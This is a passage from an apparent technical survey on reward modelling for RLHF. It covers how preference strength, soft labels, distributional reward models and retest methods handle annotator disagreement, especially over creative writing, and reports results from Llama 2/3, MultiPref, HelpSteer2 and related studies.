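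The share of pairs that annotators rated negligibly better or unsure also rose dramatically over the 14 weekly batches, as the models they were comparing improved. A developer who discards these weak pairs will therefore tend to lose more data as models get better.

As a side effect, margins pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and the large margin did so more. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on calibrating rewards.

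### What Llama 3 did instead

Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". On its own, this might suggest that Meta had stopped using preference strength and now treated every pair alike.

Meta had started filtering pairs by preference strength. Annotators still rated each preference on four levels, now called significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. For both the reward model and the later training of the language model, Meta used pairs from the top two levels and discarded pairs with "similar responses". Presumably, this means Meta dropped every pair rated slightly or marginally better.

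Meta's removal of the margin is therefore poor evidence that preference strength doesn't matter, because Meta also went from giving weak pairs relatively less influence to excluding them. With only the top two preference levels left, Llama 2's large margins would have been 3 and 2, so a margin had much less variation to capture.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says this filtering follows Llama 2. Yet Touvron and colleagues report training Llama 2's helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness data, and their margin table includes a value for unsure pairs. The Llama 3 preference data statistics don't break the pairs down by strength of preference, so they don't show how much the filter removed. About 82% of the comparisons fall under "General English", and there is no separate category for creative writing.

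Lambert notes that using preference strength has improved training in some work but has not become standard practice.

### Estimating strength with ten reward models

Many datasets don't record how strongly people preferred one response to the other. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated this by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the data in a different order for each. They used each pair's average reward gap across the ten models as its preference strength.

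The average strength was below 0 for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models favoured the response people had rejected, even after training on those labels. It was 0.0027, nearly a tie, for a pair about setting up a running routine, in which one response asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted. It was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one agreed to.

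As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a held-out set. Its labels matched the human ones on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near 0 and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They then divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other six tenths produced models that did better than guessing, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best one.

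The near-ties taught the new models almost nothing, which seems to count strongly against the view that weak preferences are evidence, but the test is partly circular. The first ten models had already trained on those pairs and learned no pattern that explained the labels, so another model of the same kind was unlikely to learn one. In Llama 2's "slightly better" pairs, by contrast, a person had judged the preference to be weak, and a reward model could still predict it better than chance.

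Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Reversing the labels on the weakest fifth of the data improved accuracy, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong by the standard of the validation set.
- Label smoothing, which replaces every certain win in a group with the same softer target 1 − α, helped on the strongest tenth. There, the ordinary loss fell quickly to 0 as the reward model picked up superficial patterns.
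- An adaptive margin, equal to the pair's estimated strength, brought only a small gain on the strongest tenth alone but a clear one across all the data.

Smoothing helped on the pairs with the least doubt about the answer because it prevented overfitting. This isn't evidence that a soft target captures disagreement, since α doesn't depend on how anyone voted.

Unlike Llama 2's margin, the adaptive margin can also be negative. One pair, about how to study for a test, had a strength of −5.86. Using that as the margin cuts the pair's push at a gap of 0 from 0.5 to 0.003. The running pair, with a margin of almost 0, keeps the full 0.5. The method therefore effectively ignores labels that the ensemble contradicts but barely changes the weight of near-ties. As with the Skywork pipeline, some of the contradicted labels may reflect a minority taste.

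Wang and colleagues trained language models against each reward model without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Late in training, the language models moved away quickly and erratically if the reward model was the ordinary one or used only a margin. They moved away steadily if the reward model was trained with the suspect labels reversed or softened. With GPT-4 as the judge, all the new methods clearly improved responses to harmful prompts but improved responses to ordinary helpful prompts less.

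### Comparing one preference with another

People may find it hard to rate the strength of a preference on a fixed scale. One annotator's "slightly better" can be another's "better", even when they agree on the winner. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the loss requires the first pair's reward gap to exceed the second's. The method uses the weaker pair's current gap as the margin and holds it fixed during the update, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

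They tested the idea with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Instead of a reward score, DPO uses how much training has raised a response's probability above the original model's. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which language models had scored each response, so they knew the true difference in scores. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is measured on held-out pairs, and the win rate is against a model trained with plain DPO, which had an accuracy of 71.2%.

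| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| True score difference as a margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| True score difference as a weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, every pair used equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, pairs matched at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Using every pair equally gave much better accuracy, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to weak pairs. But that model did worse on strong pairs, and people who care more about writing quality than judging accuracy would prefer the version trained with random matching. Random matching groups preference pairs in twos, and only the stronger of each two trains the model directly. This favours strong preferences without excluding any by a cut-off. A pair at the 90th percentile of strength is nine times as likely to be the stronger one as a pair at the 10th percentile.

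This supports giving weak pairs less influence, with some reservations. The judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share that dataset's blind spots, and its judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's only 69% of the time. The random version's lead over true margins was small in this test, although it grew to about five points when GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences for 5,000 pairs. No people compared preferences in either experiment, and a difference between two model-generated scores is not the same as disagreement between readers.

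A margin can also give weak pairs more influence. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, first had GPT-4 rate the strength of HH-RLHF preferences on a four-level scale like Llama 2's. Margins based on those ratings raised accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%, a gain about as modest as Meta's. To avoid the cost of ratings, they then proposed using the average reward gap in each training batch as the margin for every pair below that average. This rule gives near-ties and mistaken labels more influence. If the average is 1, a pair with a gap of 0 has a push of 0.73 instead of 0.5, while a pair with a gap of 2 keeps its ordinary push of 0.12.

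### Evidence for soft labels

Supporters of soft labels go further than giving weak pairs less weight. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their votes rather than a noisy estimate of one right answer. In their view, a model trained to match a 60–40 split should predict 60–40, and certainty is a fault.

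Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three classification tasks: whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a message is, and what an ambiguous photo shows. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the first task and made no significant difference on the other two. They also brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Singh and colleagues report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but their results show reductions of 32% for the photos, 13% for the sentences and 16% for politeness, an average of about 20%.

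The politeness task is the closest to judging creative writing, because it is a matter of perception and had only 6.7 annotators per message. The soft-label model's uncertainty tracked annotator disagreement more closely than the majority-label model's did, with a 24% higher correlation. This is encouraging, but soft labels are easier to apply to politeness than to a pair of poems, because a classifier can give each of the five politeness levels its own probability, while a reward model has to represent both preference and disagreement with a single gap between scores. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on preference pairs, training on every vote still did not make reward gaps a reliable sign of dispute.

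The argument also assumes that the disagreement is legitimate. If a tenth of the votes are careless clicks, a soft label includes those clicks and teaches the model to reproduce them. Soft labels reduce the harm from a mistaken vote by counting it in proportion to its share of the votes, but they don't identify which votes are mistaken.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether the form of the label matters when the votes are the same. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by many people. With all the votes, sampling a new vote for each photo on every pass through the data did about as well as using soft labels, with average losses of 0.505 and 0.510 (lower is better). Majority labels did much worse, at 0.728. With only five votes per photo, sampling did somewhat better than soft labels, at 0.560 against 0.586, and its advantage was larger for photos whose five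 votes poorly matched the full distribution. With only five runs of each method, no single comparison was significant after correction for the number of tests.

This probably doesn't mean that developers of reward models should sample votes. The photo models trained for 200 passes through the data, so they saw many different votes on each image. When the researchers drew a new vote only every 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. Touvron and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass because training longer led to overfitting. In a single pass, sampling uses only one vote per pair, while a soft label reflects all of them.

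### What three votes can show

The budget argument for filtering also applies to soft labels. Three annotators will vote 2–1 for A about 24% of the time whether 90% of readers prefer A or only 35% do. After a 2–1 vote, a 95% confidence interval for the share of readers who prefer A runs from 9% to 99%, so a soft label of 0.67 is close to a guess for that one pair.

The objection is weaker when a reward model learns from many similar pairs. The soft-label loss is linear in q, so errors in individual vote shares cancel out on average. If 65% of readers prefer rhyme, the vote shares across many pairs of rhymed and unrhymed poems will average 65%, even with three votes each. Majority labels and filters don't preserve this average. The table shows the average target across many pairs with the same true split, and the best gap for that target.

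| Use of three votes | True split of 65–35 | True split of 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, or every vote | 0.65 (gap 0.62) | 0.90 (gap 2.20) |
| Majority vote | 0.72 (gap 0.94) | 0.97 (gap 3.55) |
| Unanimous pairs only | 0.86 (gap 1.86) | 0.999 (gap 6.59) |

Keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree triples the reward gap that best fits the labels, which makes a moderate majority preference look like a near-consensus. HelpSteer3-Preference's filtering rule has this effect on pairs with three ratings. Adding annotators doesn't fix the problem under majority voting either. When 65% of annotators prefer one response, going from three votes to five raises the average target from 0.72 to 0.76, further from the true 0.65.

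The defence assumes that the reward model generalises across similar pairs, but a large model may instead memorise the 0.67 on each one. It also assumes that the developer knows which pairs are similar, or that the reward model can learn this. Readers may disagree about poems for a different reason each time, which would leave little to average.

Unanimous votes can also overstate agreement. If the true split is 65–35, three annotators will still all agree 32% of the time, and the soft label will then be a certain win. A common statistical correction is to add one imaginary vote to each side. A 3–0 vote becomes 0.8, with a best gap of 1.39, and a 2–1 vote becomes 0.6, with a best gap of 0.41. This prevents extreme targets but understates preferences that really are unanimous.

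### Strong feelings and wide agreement

Margins usually come from how strongly one person felt, and soft labels from how many people agreed. Strong preferences and broad agreement often go together. Touvron and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on pairs where the responses were more distinct. But a reader may feel strongly about a choice that half the other readers would reverse, especially on matters of taste.

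*ResponseRank* treats both as noisy signals of the same underlying strength. It groups comparisons, for example by annotator, sorts each group by a signal, and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the comparisons ranked higher. Only the order within a group matters, so it doesn't matter if one annotator uses the top of the scale more often than another. For a group with a single comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations that used response times as the signal, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data.

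Kaufmann and colleagues compared annotator agreement with stated preference strength on MultiPref. Ranking pairs by agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by stated strength gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This may be because agreement pools several people's judgments, while stated strength depends on how one person reads the scale. The result suggests that adding a second annotator may be more useful than getting a finer rating from the first.

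Averaging the ratings can also hide the difference between the two signals. In the table, MultiPref's five-point scale runs from −2 to +2, with positive ratings favouring A.

| Four ratings | Average rating | Share preferring A | Best gap with a soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 100% | No limit |
| +2, +2, +2, −2 | +1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

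A margin based on the average rating treats the first two rows alike, although one has a firm dissenter and the other has none. A soft label separates them, but it gives the unanimous slight preference the wider gap. Neither method separates the third row, where four readers saw little difference between two poems, from the fourth, where each reader strongly preferred one poem to the other. A soft label of 0.5 trains the reward model to score both poems equally, though no reader in the fourth row thought they were equally good.

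## The case for treating disagreement as information about taste

Margins and soft labels both leave the reward model with one score per response, so a pair that divides readers into two firm camps can look the same as a near-tie. People who want reward models to represent disagreement think this loses the useful information that readers have two reasonable tastes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that variation between annotators is worth preserving as an end in itself, which is what *Selbstzweck* means in German. It asks developers to release every annotator's preferences instead of a merged label.

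The argument depends on the factual claim that annotators disagree mostly because they want different things, not because some of them made mistakes. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the disputed samples that HelpSteer2's public release had left out.

### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. They then read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of sampled disputes in each category.

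| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two layouts for a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The "Jabberwocky" bean recipes | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Two ways to "pretend" to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
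| Safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two replies to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm in a mathematical answer | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotation errors, explain most disputes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of them. Errors are still common, and in HelpSteer2 they came up slightly more often than aesthetic taste.

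The aesthetic taste category covers requests for creative writing and help with writing, but it doesn't include every disputed creative pair. If two readers disagree about a story because one finds it too long, that would count as verbosity. With samples this small, the 14% and 22% could easily come from the same underlying rate.

The coders agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping sets. But the coders could agree with each other and still be wrong about why the annotators disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, so a coder can attribute a split to style when a careless click caused it. Coding a sample of agreed pairs for the same differences would show whether those differences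 are more common in disputed pairs.

### When the losing response is also acceptable

Chua and colleagues asked their Malaysian participants to judge each response separately instead of choosing a winner. Participants rated 625 of 963 responses "acceptable", and in 225 of 321 cases they accepted more than one of the three responses to a prompt.

A rule that keeps only the most accepted response hides much of this. The third response in each set won on 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority of participants accepted it on 73. The first response won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although the second had more acceptances overall, 220 to 212. Ties may explain some of that reversal, because on 44 prompts no single response had the most acceptances and the rule picked a winner arbitrarily.

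As with the study's 79% figure, random acceptance could explain most of these counts. Participants accepting responses at random would accept more than one on about 72% of occasions, and they actually did so on 70%. A stricter test counts only the prompts where all three participants accepted the same two or more responses. There were 23 of these, and random acceptance would produce about 20.

The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice. Two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation into local culture rather than a personal insult. These questions were about values, not creative writing, but the same method could be useful for poems. A 3–1 vote looks the same whether everyone likes both poems or dislikes both, and asking about each poem separately would distinguish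 the two cases.

### Looking for disputes in ordinary reward scores

If disagreement is information, a reward model should at least distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For an ordinary reward model, they treated a small gap between the two responses' rewards as the sign of a dispute.

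Each model is built on Llama 3 8B. The table also gives accuracy, which is how often the model scored the annotator's choice above the other response.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
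| Regression on merged scores | | | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression on every score | | | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The first four models were slightly worse than chance at identifying disputed pairs. Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident, even on pairs where annotators agreed. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average predicted preference for the model's favoured response fell from 79% to 67%.

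Two large published reward models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 0.494 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 0.400. Reversing the test, so that large gaps count as signs of dispute, would raise the Nemotron score to 0.600, close to the best MultiPref result in the table. Large gaps may accompany dispute because annotators split most sharply when responses differ in obvious ways, such as length or format, and these differences also affect the reward model's scores.

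### A reward with a mean and a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' main version gives each response a normal distribution, where the mean μ is how much people like it on average and the standard deviation σ is how much their opinions differ. They trained it in four steps.

1. The model reads a prompt and a response and predicts μ and σ. It does the same for the other response.
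2. These values give a distribution for the difference between the two rewards. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for annotators judging similar responses alike, and it increases with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.
3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a strong preference for A. The same cut-offs with negative signs apply to B.
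4. The area under the curve between the cut-offs gives the predicted share of annotators for each label. Training brings these shares closer to the actual votes, as measured by KL divergence.

This separates two cases that a soft label merges. Suppose two poems have the same mean reward and ρ is 0.

| σ for each poem | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Strong preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
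| 0.5 | 52% | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | 30% |

When σ is 0.5, most readers see little difference between the poems. When σ is 2, 60% of readers strongly prefer one poem, but they split evenly over which one.

To find disputes after training, Zhang and colleagues calculated |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. The value is low when the means are close, the spreads are wide, or both. This gave the AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.582, with about the same accuracy as ordinary models. The earlier mean-and-variance model learned only which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of each preference, and it did worse on every measure in the table. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from keeping vote details that developers usually discard.

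The five-score classifier did best at finding disputes. It predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the predicted shares for 1 and 5. The product is high only when it predicts that some people will hate the response and others will love it.

### Giving the spread a fixed scale

Many datasets record only who won, which causes a problem for mean-and-variance models. With independent normal rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is

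P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so votes alone can't fix the size of the spread. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs do fix it, but they need annotators to record ties and strong preferences.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this with two extra labels for each response, called anchors. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of readers place the response above each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on a standard normal curve, then

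σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

If the threshold for "not poor" is −1 and the threshold for "excellent" is 1, a plain poem that 84% of readers put above the low threshold and 16% above the high one has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1. An ornate poem with shares of 69% and 31% has the same mean but a σ of about 2. Chua and colleagues' question about acceptability would supply one of these thresholds, but it couldn't separate the mean from the spread by itself because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

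The method improved accuracy on RewardBench. After training on MultiPref, a 3-billion-parameter model with soft labels scored 71.7%, the mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 73.2%, and versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. The gain was less consistent on other preference benchmarks. On PPE-P, the version with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the soft-label model's 59.3%.

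These gains are weak evidence that the model learned about readers. The anchors came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so training also passed on those models' quality judgments, which could raise accuracy even if the new model represented disagreement no better. The mathematics also treats each anchor as the judgment of a randomly chosen reader, so if one judge supplies all the anchors, the spread the model learns may partly reflect how hard that judge's scores are to predict.

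The data preparation also discarded every pair with an even vote, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, this removes all the 2–2 splits, the clearest candidates for a division of taste.

### Two groups of readers, one curve

A normal distribution has a single peak. If half of readers score a poem 1 and half score it 5, the best-fitting curve has a standard deviation of 2 and peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to remove this limit using diffusion, a method from image generators. A frozen language model processes the prompt and response, and a small network turns random noise into a reward over several steps. Repeating this with new noise produces many sample rewards, which can form one cluster or several.

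Wang and colleagues compared the predicted distributions with repeated human annotations and found more separate peaks as disagreement grew. The model may have learned about groups of readers, but in the version trained only on preference pairs, the peaks could also come from the training targets. Pairs don't come with scores, so the researchers gave every winner one fixed target and every loser another, 1 point lower. A model that can't predict whether a response will win should therefore produce two peaks, even if readers have no settled tastes and are choosing at random. This explanation doesn't apply in the same way to the other version, which learned from 569,000 samples with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence.

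### Splits that aren't taste

Critics can accept all of these methods and still doubt that a split vote reflects real disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies annotators' disagreements over hateful and offensive posts. It is sympathetic to preserving minority judgments, but acknowledges that with three annotators, a 2–1 split could simply mean that one of them misread the post. It only hypothesizes that reward models suffer from the same problem.

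Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some annotators have no preference to record. Such an annotator might rate the same routine greeting very differently each time. A distributional model would learn a wide spread from those ratings, which developers might mistake for diverse values. Other annotators form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. Ghafouri and colleagues think training on such a preference can be defensible if, for example, the person would choose response A in 75% of contexts, but not if the choice depends on which response came first.

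Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy partly answers this objection, since coders could usually find a sensible reason for a disagreement. But that reason may not have been the annotator's. The objection also applies to majority labels and filters, which rely on the same votes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding responses that fail consistency checks and using pluralistic methods for genuine preferences, which they explicitly say include tastes.

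### How well models predict disputes

Even the best detectors make a lot of mistakes. At an AUROC of 0.615, a cut-off that catches half the disputed pairs would also flag about a third of the agreed ones, assuming the dispute scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

Larger language models haven't solved the problem of predicting disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters to estimate how annotators' judgments would split. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.230, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Two smaller models that they trained on human votes scored 0.003 and 0.020, although the better of the two reached 0.554 on hate speech. Disagreement about which chatbot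 response is more helpful may be much harder to predict than disagreement about hate speech.

The same two small models look better on HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators were sharply divided. The more accurate one's estimates of the vote share were off by 0.094 on average. This doesn't show that it can recognise a dispute, because a model that always guessed an even split would be off by only 0.1 on a 3–2 vote.

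Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse than conventional chat models when people strongly disagreed. Ni and colleagues read a sample of outputs on hate speech and emotion and found that in 85% of cases the reasoning models' outputs focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way. The chat models' outputs focused more on differences in people's backgrounds.

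*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports somewhat better correlations, of about 0.3 to 0.45 on three datasets. Its models could recognise items with near-perfect agreement but could hardly distinguish moderate from high disagreement. This is a serious weakness for work on taste, where moderate disagreement is probably normal and the useful question is which pairs divide readers sharply.

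The tests can understate how well these methods work. When only a few people vote on a pair, they may all agree even though a larger group would be divided, so even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes. More votes per pair would make the tests fairer, but they wouldn't make today's detectors reliable.

### What the policy can do with a spread

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so a distribution of scores has to be reduced to that number. The simplest choice is the mean, which Wang and colleagues use for standard scoring, but it removes the information about disagreement before the policy can learn from it.

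A developer can also reward a low or high percentile. The plain and ornate poems in the anchor example both have a mean of 0, but their 10th percentiles are about −1.3 and −2.6. Rewarding the 10th percentile therefore favours the plain poem, while rewarding the 90th favours the ornate one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found that lower percentiles gave better results when the reward model was used to choose the best of several responses. The results were judged by another reward model, and by that measure they support penalising uncertain responses. But the judge gave each response only one score, which couldn't show that a minority of readers would love a poem. Applied to fiction, the same penalty would steer a policy away from divisive writing, so even a reward model that represents taste in detail could lead to blander work.

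A spread also doesn't show who likes what. It can show that readers divide over ornate verse, but not whether the person typing the prompt wants it. To predict that, the reward model needs information about the reader, such as the written opinions that Bakker and colleagues gave theirs. A spread doesn't show why people disagree, either. A policy could respond to an ambiguous request by asking a question, and to a division of taste by offering two versions, but the spread is the same in both cases.

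There is some evidence that preserving disagreement can help a policy. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings and measured how much each reduced the trained model's toxicity.

| Treatment of ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
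| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 |

Requiring full consensus did far worse than keeping every rating, which is a problem for advocates of strict filters. But it presumably also left fewer examples to learn from, which may explain some of the difference. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so most of the benefit didn't depend on representing a full distribution. Most people share the goal of reducing toxicity, so it is a poor stand-in for taste in poetry.

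### A detector is also a filter

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use a model to identify disputed pairs, then remove them or handle them specially during training, so that the policy doesn't learn to favor a single viewpoint. They add that training such a detector costs less than collecting several votes on every pair. The lower cost counters the budget argument for filtering, but it also makes filtering cheaper.

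They recommend removing divisive prompts outright from benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. On MultiPref, their judge declared a winner for 73.1% of pairs with an agreed preference and 76.0% of the most sharply disputed ones, so disputes did not make it more likely to call a tie. They used the five-score classifier to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the top 50, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight were underspecified. Six of those had a response that asked for clarification, and that response lost on five of them.

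Removing prompts that people disagree about makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure general ability, since a policy shouldn't lose points for a reasonable choice. Removing them would be harder to justify for creative writing, where it could leave the benchmark with only the stories and poems that people already agree about.

The filters in HelpSteer2 and its successors need several annotations on each training pair. A detector needs only the text, so it could also remove pairs that only one person judged. If it has learned that ornate verse tends to divide readers, it could drop a comparison between two ornate poems even if every reader would prefer the same one.

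## Is disagreement over creative writing error or taste?

Each position on disputed pairs depends on a guess about why readers disagree. A filter mainly removes bad labels if most split votes on poems and stories come from careless or indifferent annotators, but it removes evidence of taste if they come from readers who want different things. Zhang and colleagues' coders could find a plausible reason for most disputes, but they couldn't tell whether that reason had influenced the annotator. Researchers need to see the same person make several choices to find out.

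### Testing readers against themselves

The simplest way to tell error from taste is to show annotators the same pair again once they have had time to forget it. Someone who picks their usual favourite from a pair with probability p will repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% if they choose at random and 68% if p is 80%. Two people with the same favourites and a p of 80% would also agree with each other 68% of the time. So if annotators agree with one another as often as they agree with themselves, noise can explain all the disagreement. If they agree with themselves much more often, they probably have different tastes.

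*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store information about their users, had ten participants compare the same pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the difference between those two rates could be chance, and the 59% is not reliably above the 50% expected by chance. The team still used the result as a reason to keep only the strong preferences for its reward model, which left 291 of 673. These were everyday queries, so the result is weak evidence about fiction.

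A retest can also determine how much weight each annotator gets. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies what people want robots to do, repeats 20 scenes for every participant and gives more weight to those who answer consistently. A person with unusual but consistent preferences keeps their full influence under this rule.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check a reader's consistency without showing them the same pair twice. Someone who prefers poem A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A person clicking at random will pass this check 75% of the time with three poems, but only 12% of the time if they compare all ten pairs from a set of five. The paper presents the theory and leaves experiments for later. Honest readers could also fail the check if, for example, they prefer A to B for its rhythm, B to C for its imagery and C to A for its ending.

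Passing these tests doesn't prove that an annotator has a taste in poetry. An annotator who always picks the longer poem will repeat every choice and never contradict themselves. Researchers would also have to check whether something as simple as length predicts the annotator's choices.

### Splitting ratings into shared taste, private taste and noise

Retests of literary taste seem to be rare, and the best-developed work uses pictures, faces and voices. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced a method for faces that has many people rate the same items twice. It then splits the variation in their ratings into parts:

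- Shared taste is the variation between items' average ratings. It is large when people like the same things.
- Private taste is how far a person departs from those averages in the same way both times.
- Noise is the change in a person's rating of the same item between sessions.

Without the second round of ratings, private taste and noise can't be told apart. In MultiPref and similar datasets, each person rates each item only once, so the data show that an annotator disagreed with the others but not whether that annotator would do so again.

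*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 95 women, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. The table gives the results for the women who rated by their own taste and leaves out some small differences between the sessions.

| Share of variation in ratings | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
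| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people scoring everything higher | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Hönekopp's "beholder index" is private taste as a share of private and shared taste combined. It was 0.74 for the artworks and 0.36 for the faces. This version excludes people's tendency to score everything high or low. That makes it the right version for preference pairs, because the tendency doesn't affect which of two items a person prefers.

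The next table uses the same figures to estimate how these women would have voted on pairs, assuming that ratings follow bell curves and that there are no ties.

| Agreement on which of two items is better | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| One person, a week apart | 76% | 79% |
| Two people | 56% | 67% |
| Two people, with all noise removed | 58% | 72% |

Two women's votes on abstract art would agree only 56% of the time, but each woman would repeat about three quarters of her own choices. Removing all the noise would raise agreement between them by only about 2 points, because nearly all the disagreement would come from liking different paintings. A developer who saw only the agreement rate might reasonably want to discard the votes as almost random. Some of each woman's consistency may come from remembering the first session, but with 100 artworks to rate, memory probably explains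 only part of it.

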